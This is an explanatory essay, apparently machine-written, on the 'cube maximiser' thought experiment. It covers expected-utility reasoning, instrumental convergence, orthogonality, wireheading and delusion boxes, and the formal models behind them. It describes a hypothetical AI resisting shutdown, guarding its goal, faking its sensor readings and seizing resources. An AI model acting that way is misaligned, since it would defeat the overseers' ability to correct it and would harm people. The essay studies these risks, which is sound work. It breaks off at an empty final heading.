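# Trivial goals in a utility-maximising AI: expansion, prediction of threats and deception of the agent

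## The thought experiment and the ideas it rests on

A cube maximiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only goal is to fill as much of space as possible with small cubes. Philosophers and AI researchers use it, along with the older and better-known paperclip maximiser, to work out what a very capable machine would do with a trivial goal, meaning one that is simple to state and of no value to people. The cubes stand in for any goal that leaves out everything people care about. Because cubes are dull, readers are less tempted to attribute human motives to the machine.

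The argument depends on distinguishing final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants only because they help it achieve its final goals. "Wants" here doesn't imply feelings. The cube maximiser's final goal is cubes. Furnaces, electricity and spare parts are instrumental, and it would drop any of them if it found a better way to make cubes. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong uses a rough behavioural test for goals, which is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals.

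### How the agent chooses

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The cube maximiser has about the simplest one imaginable: the number is the total volume of cubes. Since the agent can rarely be sure what will follow from an action, it also needs probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For an action *a*,

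EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome.

Suppose the machine sits in a warehouse and has two plans. It can quietly fill the warehouse with cubes, or it can try to get hold of a nearby mountain range and turn the rock into cubes. With made-up figures:

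| Outcome | Utility | Probability under the warehouse plan | Probability under the mountain plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone switches it off before it makes a cube | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| It fills the warehouse | 10 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| It converts the mountain range | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The warehouse plan has an expected utility of 0.05 × 0 + 0.94 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.4. The mountain plan has an expected utility of 0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.10 × 1,000 = 103, so the machine chooses it despite the 60% chance of shutdown. Moving one percentage point of probability from shutdown to the mountain range would add 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, as much as a whole warehouse of cubes. The machine will therefore give up cubes to make shutdown less likely, as long as it gains more expected utility than it loses, even though its utility function contains no term for survival.

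In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture given in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) explains why we might expect a clever machine to maximise expected utility. He gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller goes round in circles, spending time and energy without ending up anywhere better by their own standards, and other agents can exploit the loop. According to the expected utility theorem, as Omohundro presents it, an agent that is not vulnerable to this kind of loss must behave as if it maximised expected utility. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself would then have an incentive to remove its own inconsistencies, provided the repair did not take too many resources.

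In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) finds arguments of this kind less convincing. An agent that does not expect to meet a shrewd bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. That seems right, and it limits what the theorem can show. The pure maximiser is a useful limiting case because it is easy to reason about, but a real system might stop well short of it.

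### From a mathematical conjecture to titanium cubes

An early version of the idea involved mathematics rather than manufacturing. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Even a purely mathematical goal can give a program a reason to acquire physical resources, because calculation needs hardware.

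The paperclip example reached print in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom first uses it to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he describes how a well-meaning team of programmers might create such a machine by making "a big mistake" in designing its goal system. The machine then turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

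Omohundro shifted attention from the odd goal to the behaviour that any goal would produce. His example in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) is a chess-playing robot. He argues that, unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In the lecture he compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

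*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, traces the paperclip story to a message by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the extropians mailing list. According to the entry, many readers took the story to be about an AI that somebody had told to make paperclips. That would be an outer alignment failure, in which humans specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which humans give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary from outside. The new name refers to microscopic paperclip-shaped squiggles, which, unlike paperclips, nobody would ask an AI to make.

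Yudkowsky's account is a later statement of what he intended, and Bostrom's description of programmers making a big mistake fits the older reading better. Once the machine has the goal, it behaves the same way in both versions. They differ on how likely such a machine is, because checking the instructions more carefully does not protect against a goal that nobody wrote down. Whether training produces goals of that sort is an empirical question.

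The cubes come from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their entry *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?* describes an AI that tries to make as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. In a footnote, they respond to readers who find a single objective too artificial. They suppose an AI with all sorts of complicated preferences, most of which can be satisfied with a few stars' worth of energy. If it prefers to spend whatever is left on cubes, then for all the remaining stars it behaves like a cube maximiser, apart from defending the few it needs for its other interests. The argument therefore also applies to an AI with many interests, as long as one has no ceiling and the others take few resources to satisfy.

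### What almost any goal would call for

Omohundro called the behaviours on his list "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. An advanced AI would be inclined to model its own workings and improve them. It would express its goals as an explicit utility function so that its later versions serve the same ends, and it would try to act as a rational economic agent. It would protect its utility function from change, the instruments with which it measures utility from corruption, and itself from harm. It would also acquire resources, which he lists as space, time, matter and free energy, and use them efficiently. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds replication, because a system that spreads copies of itself over a wide area loses less when one fails.

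Self-protection provoked the most resistance. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it plays no chess when it is off, then it should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, while members of his lecture audiences stood up red in the face to dispute it.

Bostrom reduced the list to five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping the same final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the general claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return but do it every year to avoid trouble. The cube maximiser's interest in staying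 switched on is likewise a means to its final goal.

Keeping the same final goal matters most in the cube case, since it explains why the machine would not stop wanting to make cubes. It judges every option, including rewriting itself, by its current goal. A version of itself that cared about music would make fewer cubes, so it would reject that rewrite. Both men list exceptions. An agent might alter its goals so that others can trust its promises, or delete a part of a large utility function that it never expects to need. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds a desire for retribution to deter attackers. None of these gives a cube maximiser much reason to give up cubes, although a desire for retribution would change how it deals with other agents.

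### Why a trivial goal is not a sign of low intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no restriction on what its final goal can be. It is his answer to an objection that people new to the cube maximiser often raise, that anything so clever would notice how pointless cubes are. By intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis takes its name from a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the machine to an excellent driver who doesn't want to go anywhere you would like to go.

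The argument for the thesis, in the supplement's entry *Orthogonality*, starts from a person who has to sell titanium cubes to feed a family. This person will keep making cubes even after realising that cubes are boring. So someone can be skilled at making cubes efficiently without having any interest in them, as long as something else supplies the motive. If whatever machinery works out how to make the cubes were connected directly to the action system, the result would be a mind that makes cubes because its calculations favour cubes, with no family or wage to motivate it.

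Armstrong writes that the thesis is false if "taken literally", so he defends a narrower version. An agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal so complicated that it takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that held it. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals of unmanageable complexity. Making cubes is clearly neither. Denying the thesis, he argues, means claiming that for some goal, no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue it, a human society with a million years and enormous resources would fail to design one, and a highly motivated society could not achieve the goal by its own efforts either. This is very hard to believe about cubes, since a large country would make them if it were paid enough.

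The main philosophical objection comes from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover those facts, and perhaps nobody can fully grasp them without being moved to act on them. Armstrong cites a published argument of this type by A. Kornai, who builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's view that every agent must act in accordance with all other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If the argument works, a good enough reasoner would find it and would have to put those rights ahead of the cubes.

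Bostrom gives several replies. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, the objection fails at once. But the thesis does not depend on Hume, because an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs recommend, or it might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers give the word. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at prediction and planning, the abilities that make a machine dangerous.

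This reply relies partly on a narrow definition of intelligence, which leaves an objection open. If nobody can predict people well without understanding moral facts, and nobody can understand those facts without caring about them, then anything skilled at predicting people would also care about morality, however narrowly intelligence is defined. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the second premise. They argue that their machine could "ace a written exam on ethics" and still choose whichever option yields the most cubes. Armstrong's observation that eminent scientists have varied in character, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, gives them some support. The support is weak, though, because every example is human, and a determined moral realist can say that none of these scientists fully understood morality.

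*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises defenders of the thesis for moving from the claim that an unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that one is likely. The careful statements of the thesis do not do this. Bostrom says in a footnote that it implies nothing about how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same, and Armstrong thinks it matters to AI designers mainly as a warning. The thesis removes one reason for dismissing the cube maximiser without giving any reason to expect one.

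### From the goal to deception

The argument about how such a machine would behave, if it existed, has five steps: goal, expansion, information, rivals and deception. *The Superintelligent Will* already covers all five, though in very unequal detail.

The goal has no stopping point, because another cube always counts for something. This leads to expansion, since cubes need matter and room, and most of both lies beyond the Earth. Bostrom expects the result would typically be a sphere of infrastructure growing outwards from the home planet.

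A machine about to commit that much matter has reason to seek information before it acts. Bostrom uses the standard measure of information's value, which is the expected value of the best decision with the information minus the expected value of the best decision without it. In the idealised model, which ignores the time and resources needed to get information, this value is never negative, and it is zero when the information would not change any decision. Some facts that could greatly change the machine's decisions concern rivals, meaning other agents that might reach the matter first or stop the project. Bostrom discusses this case only briefly, saying that a superintelligence that cannot rule out equally powerful competitors faces strategic complications that "we do not currently fully comprehend".

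Bostrom addresses deception in a footnote, observing that a superintelligent agent may assign significant probability to living in a computer simulation in which another superintelligence generates everything it perceives. Its best action would then depend partly on what sort of simulation it thinks it is in. A machine that carefully models unseen rivals to protect its cubes may therefore change its behaviour to suit beings it has never encountered, even if they do not exist.

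## Writing the goal down: cubes in the world or cubes on the sensors

A person told to "fill space with cubes" can go and look at what is there. A machine has only camera images and other sensor readings, plus whatever it infers from them. Whoever writes its utility function must decide whether the score depends on the readings or on the world itself.

Defining a cube in English, or even in physics, is easier than specifying which part of the machine's memory stands for one. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a physical definition for a machine meant to make diamonds. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and the utility of a whole history of the universe is, roughly, the total time that carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. A cube needs a similar definition, with tolerances for how flat the faces and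 how equal the edges must be, so that a physicist would know what to count.

In the forum thread *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, mlogan argues that nobody knows how to specify even "maximize paperclips" precisely enough for a formal proof. Winning at Go can be specified this way because the programmer has defined everything that can happen on the board.

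### Two scores for one warehouse

Suppose the machine has a warehouse, a camera and some software that counts the cubes in a picture. All the cubes are the same size, so their number can stand in for their volume. A utility function over observations looks only at what the sensors deliver:

U_obs(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ) = number of cubes in the latest image *o*ₜ

A utility function over states of the world counts the cubes in the warehouse. The machine cannot observe the state *s* directly, so it has to average over the states it considers possible, given *h*, its record of everything it has observed and done:

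expected U_world = Σ P(*s* | *h*) × (number of cubes in *s*)

In one day the machine can either make 100 cubes or hang a printed photograph of 1,000 cubes in front of the lens.

| Plan | Cubes on the floor | Cubes in the image | Score over observations | Score over the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make cubes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alter the camera | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

If the machine scores observations, it hangs the photograph. Even if a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it prefers the photograph whenever the chance of success is above 10%, since 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Its beliefs are accurate, including its belief that the floor is empty, but its utility function doesn't depend on the floor, so teaching it more about warehouses wouldn't help.

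A designer could deduct points for touching the camera, but the machine would then look for a method the rule didn't cover, such as paying someone else to hang the photograph. The rule would work only if it covered every such method.

### AIXI, an agent that maximises its input

Theorists often study this problem with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's prior probabilities. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation along with a reward, which is a number. It treats its surroundings as an unknown computer program and considers every program that could be producing its inputs. A program *q* that is |*q*| bits long starts with the weight 2^(−|*q*|), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight.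 This weighting is the universal prior. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI learns by eliminating programs that contradict its history. It then follows the policy π, a rule for choosing actions in response to whatever happens, with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ 2^(−|*q*|) × R(*q*, π)

where the sum runs over the surviving programs and R(*q*, π) is the total reward that the agent would receive up to some time horizon if *q* were the true environment.

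No computer can run this calculation exactly, so *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also describes AIXItl, a version that limits the length and running time of the programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, while noting that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. AIXI is also outside the world it models. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a paper in which Soares describes what changes when the agent is inside that world. The agent must use its sensor data to infer a universe that contains itself, and then learn to achieve complex goals there.

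AIXI receives its reward through its input channel, so R scores observations, and a designer who wants cubes can only arrange for cubes to produce reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends the model to a much wider class of utility functions, which can score the whole record of actions and observations. The designer could then drop the reward and count cubes in the images directly, but the function would still score the record rather than the cubes themselves.

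Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output after a while, and one can read this as a chance that the agent dies. Their extension therefore requires someone to decide what a record that breaks off is worth. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time. If each step counts half as much as the one before and nothing counts after the end, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always gambling is worth 2/3. Zero is a sensible value for lost rewards but the wrong one for cubes, which would stay on the warehouse floor after the machine had stopped looking at them.

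### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would falsify their own inputs if they could. They took an agent patterned on AIXI and split its surroundings into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which represents any means the agent has of changing what reaches its sensors. Each action consists of a part that acts on the inner environment and a program *d* that the box runs. The inner environment produces an observation *o*ᵉ, the box transforms it, and the agent receives *o* = *d*(*a*, *o*ᵉ). At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored sufficiently to assign the box's existence a probability, P(DB), that is high enough for their argument.

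The reinforcement-learning agent gets its utility from a reward between 0 and 1 that forms part of each observation. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth at least P(DB) × 1 per step. Let *r̄* be the average reward it expects from honest work. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most P(DB) × *r̄* + (1 − P(DB)) × 1, which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. Comparing the two, the agent will use the box at the latest when

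P(DB) > 1 / (2 − *r̄*)

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. If it yields 0.9, the threshold is about 91%, so a well-rewarded agent needs stronger evidence, though exploration can supply it.

The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal once, as soon as possible, and its utility function defines success by observations alone. Each step of delay halves the value. If the shortest faked sequence of observations takes 3 steps and the real job takes 10, the agent will use the box once P(DB), the probability that the box exists, exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128, so a probability of 1% is enough.

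The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A box that repeats one symbol is easier to predict than the real world. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will make fewer mistakes in learning that it has such a box than in learning everything else about its surroundings. It will therefore find the box first and use it to replace its observations of the outside world with a predictable sequence.

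Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers would want. It prefers observations that it considered improbable, because those rule out the most hypotheses. It learns nothing about the inner environment from data produced by a program it wrote itself, so it will not use the box consistently. The argument covers only an ideal version that already knows the true environment, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to act similarly.

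They present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give full proofs only where they could find them. The reasoning for the reinforcement-learning agent seems hard to fault. It doesn't depend on the universal prior, since it works for any agent of this design that comes to believe the box exists. The knowledge-seeking agent is little help to someone who wants cubes, because its utility function rewards only gaining knowledge.

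Researchers also call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their brains and neglected food. Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent with a box then acts exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact, because its reward is already at the maximum and only a change to its code could lower it. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, and they suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The machine with the photograph could therefore be dangerous even though it would make no cubes, since it could fight anyone who came to clean the lens.

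### Scoring the model instead of the sensors

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a solution based on how people think about things they can't see. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he writes that his dogs are out of sight, but that he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. He bases this on a mental model built from past observations. A film on television changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

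His agent does the same in two steps. It finds the program *q* that best explains its record *h*, and then scores the hidden states of that program:

u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × u_q(*h*, *z*)

Here *z* is one possible history of the hidden states, P(*z* | *h*, *q*) is its probability given the record and the model, and u_q is the score for that history. In the warehouse, *z* would include the cubes on the floor.

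The record must include the agent's actions as well as its observations. A machine whose record shows that it hung the photograph will infer that there are 1,000 cubes in the image and none on the floor. If it kept only the images, its model might count the photographed cubes as real and return a score near 1,000 again. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* points out that this is also why the two results are compatible, since the agents that delude themselves have utility functions over observations only.

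*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes an agent in an environment with three hidden on/off variables. These follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance of a glitch at each step. The agent can read two of the variables, and it scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It also has a delusion box, because it can overwrite both readings with any values. The agent leaves the readings alone because accurate ones let it infer the third variable correctly 99% of the time, whereas with false ones it would lose track after a few glitches and its long-run success rate would drop to 50%.

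This example rewards correct guesses, so the agent has a direct reason not to fake what it sees. A cube maximiser gets no reward for accuracy itself, but the conclusion should carry over, since the photograph adds no cubes to its model and hides the floor it has to work on. Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and has no general proof. He also notes that the agent needs to keep looking only if the world has some randomness, because an agent that has learned a fully deterministic world can predict it without observing it. That exception seems minor for cubes, because an agent with no reason to look would also have no reason to fake the picture.

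*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly finds that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility function depends only on the inner state of the world. The paper distinguishes self-delusion from another kind of cheating, in which an agent that is still learning its utility function shifts the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. For example, a machine that learned the meaning of "cube" from labelled pictures might have an incentive to interfere with the labels.

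A similar repair for AIXI replaces the reward R(*q*, π) in its formula with a utility U(*q*, π) that depends on what happens inside the program *q* when the agent follows π. Altering the camera changes what *q* sends to the agent without adding any cubes inside *q*. The new formula is short, but using it requires someone to write a function U that can find the cubes in any program.

### Finding a cube in the model

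Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why this is so hard. (An ontology here is the set of basic things that make up the world in a model.) AIXI treats its programs as black boxes. Only their outputs have a known meaning, as predictions of the next sensor reading. Even if a program contained a perfect model of every atom in the warehouse, there would be no general rule for working out the number of diamonds or cubes from its code.

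One could restrict the agent to programs that a person can read. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent, AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes made of classical, indivisible atoms, and counts the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Its designers know atomic physics but have not heard of nuclei or quantum mechanics. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. Its simplest remaining explanation is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamonds in the universe outside that computer and places no value on diamonds in ours. It makes this mistake without being deceived, by reasoning correctly from hypotheses that left out the truth.

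We would want the agent to decide that a carbon atom was really a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no known candidate formula for it. But *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) offers a method for simple cases, which translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one and applies the old utility function to the result. The translation should make the two models agree as closely as possible about what the sensors will show and what each action will do.

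De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The program started from random translations and improved them by small steps. The best result from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. The two corridors are also much more alike than classical and quantum physics.

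Cubes may be easier to define than diamonds in one respect, because a new theory of particles is unlikely to change whether a sugar lump has six faces. But according to Arbital, a rule for counting objects is likely to fail well before any new physics, when the agent finds a more efficient way to represent the same objects. Borderline cases matter too, because a maximiser looks for whatever counts as a cube and takes the fewest resources to make. If a hollow shell counts, it will make shells as thin as the definition allows.

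Hibbard proposes that the designers describe the target in words, images or mathematics, and that the agent match the description to something in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He thinks designers know enough about the physical world to make this work, but he is less confident about errors in the model. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair, and its utility function won't prevent this. The designers also can't count on correcting the definition as the model improves, because an agent that protects its current goal may remove the part of its program that makes the updates, and so preserve a mistake.

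These difficulties in writing the goal down don't show that a machine could not have it. People care about dogs, children and distant forests without a formula for any of them, and most of us still care after learning that these are made of quantum fields. Training might produce such a goal without anyone writing it, as in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story. That goal could be about objects in the world or about sensor readings, and formal work on AIXI can't determine which.

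### When someone else alters the camera

Suppose the machine scores the world through its model, and a rival hangs the photograph of 1,000 cubes overnight. The machine has no record of an action that would explain the change. If it assigns a 90% probability to the cubes being real and 10% to an empty floor behind a fake picture, it calculates an expected 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 cubes where there are none. The utility function is working properly, but the probabilities are wrong. Hibbard's repair removes the machine's reason to deceive itself but doesn't protect it from deception by others. A bad prior could cause the same error without a rival.

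The two designs would also react differently on discovering the photograph. A machine that scores images would leave it up, since the rival has given it 1,000 points without any work on its part. A machine that scores the world would take it down, because it has been planning around cubes that don't exist, and it would have good reason to add a second camera. A second camera would protect it against a rival who can reach only one lens, but not against the makers of a simulation, who would control all its sensors.

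## Why the goal leads to expansion

Suppose the designers have got past those difficulties, so that the machine's utility function really does count cubes in the world. If its cubes are all the same size and it can make *k* of them from each kilogram of suitable material, its utility from *M* kilograms is

U = *k* × *M*

This function is linear, so one more kilogram adds *k* cubes however many the machine already has. People's preferences rarely work this way. A hungry person values the first loaf of bread far more than the hundredth, and at some point another loaf isn't worth the walk to the shop. The machine, by contrast, leaves a kilogram where it is only if fetching it would use up more than a kilogram's worth of cubes.

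Linear utility also makes long shots attractive. Suppose a 5 kg probe has a one-in-a-billion chance of securing Mercury, which has a mass of about 3.3 × 10^23 kg. The expected return is 3.3 × 10^14 kg for the 5 kg used. The cube maximiser values every kilogram equally, so it does not discount this figure as it would if its utility had diminishing returns.

The formula also has no time discount, so a cube made in a billion years counts as much as one made today. If the designers had discounted future cubes by 1% a year, a cube made a thousand years from now would be worth about 0.004% of one made today. The machine would then have almost no reason to expand to other galaxies, which take millions of years to reach.

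### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

Linear utility explains why the machine would seek more matter, but it doesn't settle whether the machine would take matter from places its goal doesn't refer to, such as a town full of people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to answer that question in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

Their universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions are available only to an agent with the right resources, and actions can use resources up or produce more. "Resources" covers technology as well as matter and energy. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate score for the final state of each region:

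U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there. It acts in such a region only as a means of raising the score elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that yields new resources and replaces any it uses. Their example is building solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate at least that much. Suppose there is a region the agent doesn't care about. Let *u* be the highest total utility it can achieve in the other regions without taking resources from this one, and let *v* be a total it can achieve in those other regions with resources from a cheap lunch in this one. If *v* is greater than *u*, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region the agent doesn't care about.

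If the agent leaves the region alone, it scores at most *u* + *c*, where *c* is the region's fixed score. If it takes the region's resources, it scores *v* + *c*. Since *c* is in both totals, the agent takes the resources whenever *v* > *u*. An agent that cares a little about what happens in the region will still take them whenever *v* > *u* + Δ, where Δ is the difference in value to the agent between the best and worst things that could happen there.

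The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something. It doesn't specify how much, so an agent that removed one barrowload of soil would satisfy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on a toy example, the Bit Universe, to support the stronger claim that the agent strips the region almost bare.

Each region has *m* positions, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent scores points for 1s. It can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Here, a 0 stands for raw material, a 1 for a cube and an X for waste.

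Suppose a warehouse and the garden next door each hold four 0s, and only cubes in the warehouse count towards the agent's goal. Using the warehouse alone, the agent has to burn two 0s to convert the other two into cubes. If it burns the garden instead, it has enough energy to convert all four 0s in the warehouse, and the garden ends up as four Xs. In general, if the other regions start with at least *m* 0s between them, every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the positions in the region the agent doesn't care about.

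A machine that maximises the number of cubes anywhere scores a cube in the flowerbed the same as one in the warehouse, so it is not strictly indifferent to the garden, but this does not make the garden any safer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent which gives a region some positive weight leaves at most one 0 in it and burns or converts the rest. With equal weights, the eight 0s in the example become four cubes and four pieces of waste, and the score is the same whichever of them end up in the garden.

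### When the theorem fails

Someone who doubts the theorem's conclusion could dispute its conditions. They could argue, for example, that no cheap lunch exists because taking the region's resources would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss a version of this objection from the physicist Frank Tipler, who suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. They reply that, however abundant resources are elsewhere, the question is whether exploiting the Earth's surface yields more than it uses. Each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter, and people already make a living from it with much cruder tools than such machines would have.

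For an agent with linear utility, this reply seems right, but the theorem also requires that the machine can spare whatever it needs to get started, which lends Tipler's argument some support. If every digger would be more useful on Mercury, the machine can leave the Earth until later. But a machine that can build more diggers will eventually have some to spare, so this condition does little more than give people extra time.

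The theorem also fails if the extra resources wouldn't improve the outcome, as could happen with a goal that has a maximum, or if the agent cares so much about the region that Δ is larger than anything it could gain elsewhere. But an agent that cares about a region may still interfere with it. In the Bit Universe, an agent that gives a region a very high weight fills it with as many 1s as it can, even if the residents want something else.

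Finally, the agent in the model is more or less omniscient. It always finds the best strategy, and it stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model has no natural way to represent damage to the agent. Other agents are only parts of the environment, and it can already predict their reactions. A real program might never discover the strategy the theorem describes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their results will look trivial to anyone who already accepts Omohundro's argument about resources. I don't consider that a fault, because the formal model is useful here mainly for making the assumptions explicit.

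### From Mercury to other galaxies

The most detailed estimate of how much such a machine could get comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), whose *Eternity in six hours* examines how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies. They were interested in why we see no aliens, but the engineering would be the same for a machine. They assume that people can eventually copy anything that happens in nature, including self-replication, and that any task people can do can be automated.

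The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power equipment that digs up the planet, launches the material into orbit and turns it into more solar collectors, which beam energy back to speed up the digging. If each batch takes five years to process, dismantling the whole planet takes a little over 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. The collectors then surround the Sun and capture much of its light.

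That energy launches probes at every galaxy within range, without stopping at nearer ones on the way. Each probe carries a replicator, a device that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds whatever comes next, including more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator weighs 30 grams. They point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and builds an oak tree, which makes more acorns. Most of a probe's launch mass is the rocket that slows it down on arrival.

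| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket for slowing down | Farthest reach, in billions of light years | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The fusion probes take the longest to power because they weigh 15 tonnes each, compared with 5 kg for each antimatter probe. If the replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, powering the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years of the collectors' output, which is still very little time compared with the journeys.

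So the energy estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. Dust is a more serious worry. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe, and the number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with the density of such grains. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes are needed for each of the most distant galaxies. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives roughly 700 trillion. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. They also accept that if they are wrong about dust by a factor of ten, it would be hard to leave the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes ours.

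Unlike a human civilisation, a cube maximiser would lose nothing when distant galaxies drift out of contact, because its cubes don't need to communicate. It would still need every probe to keep the same goal. Sending probes directly would help, since two or three generations of replicators would be enough to reach nearly every available star.

### What a year's delay costs

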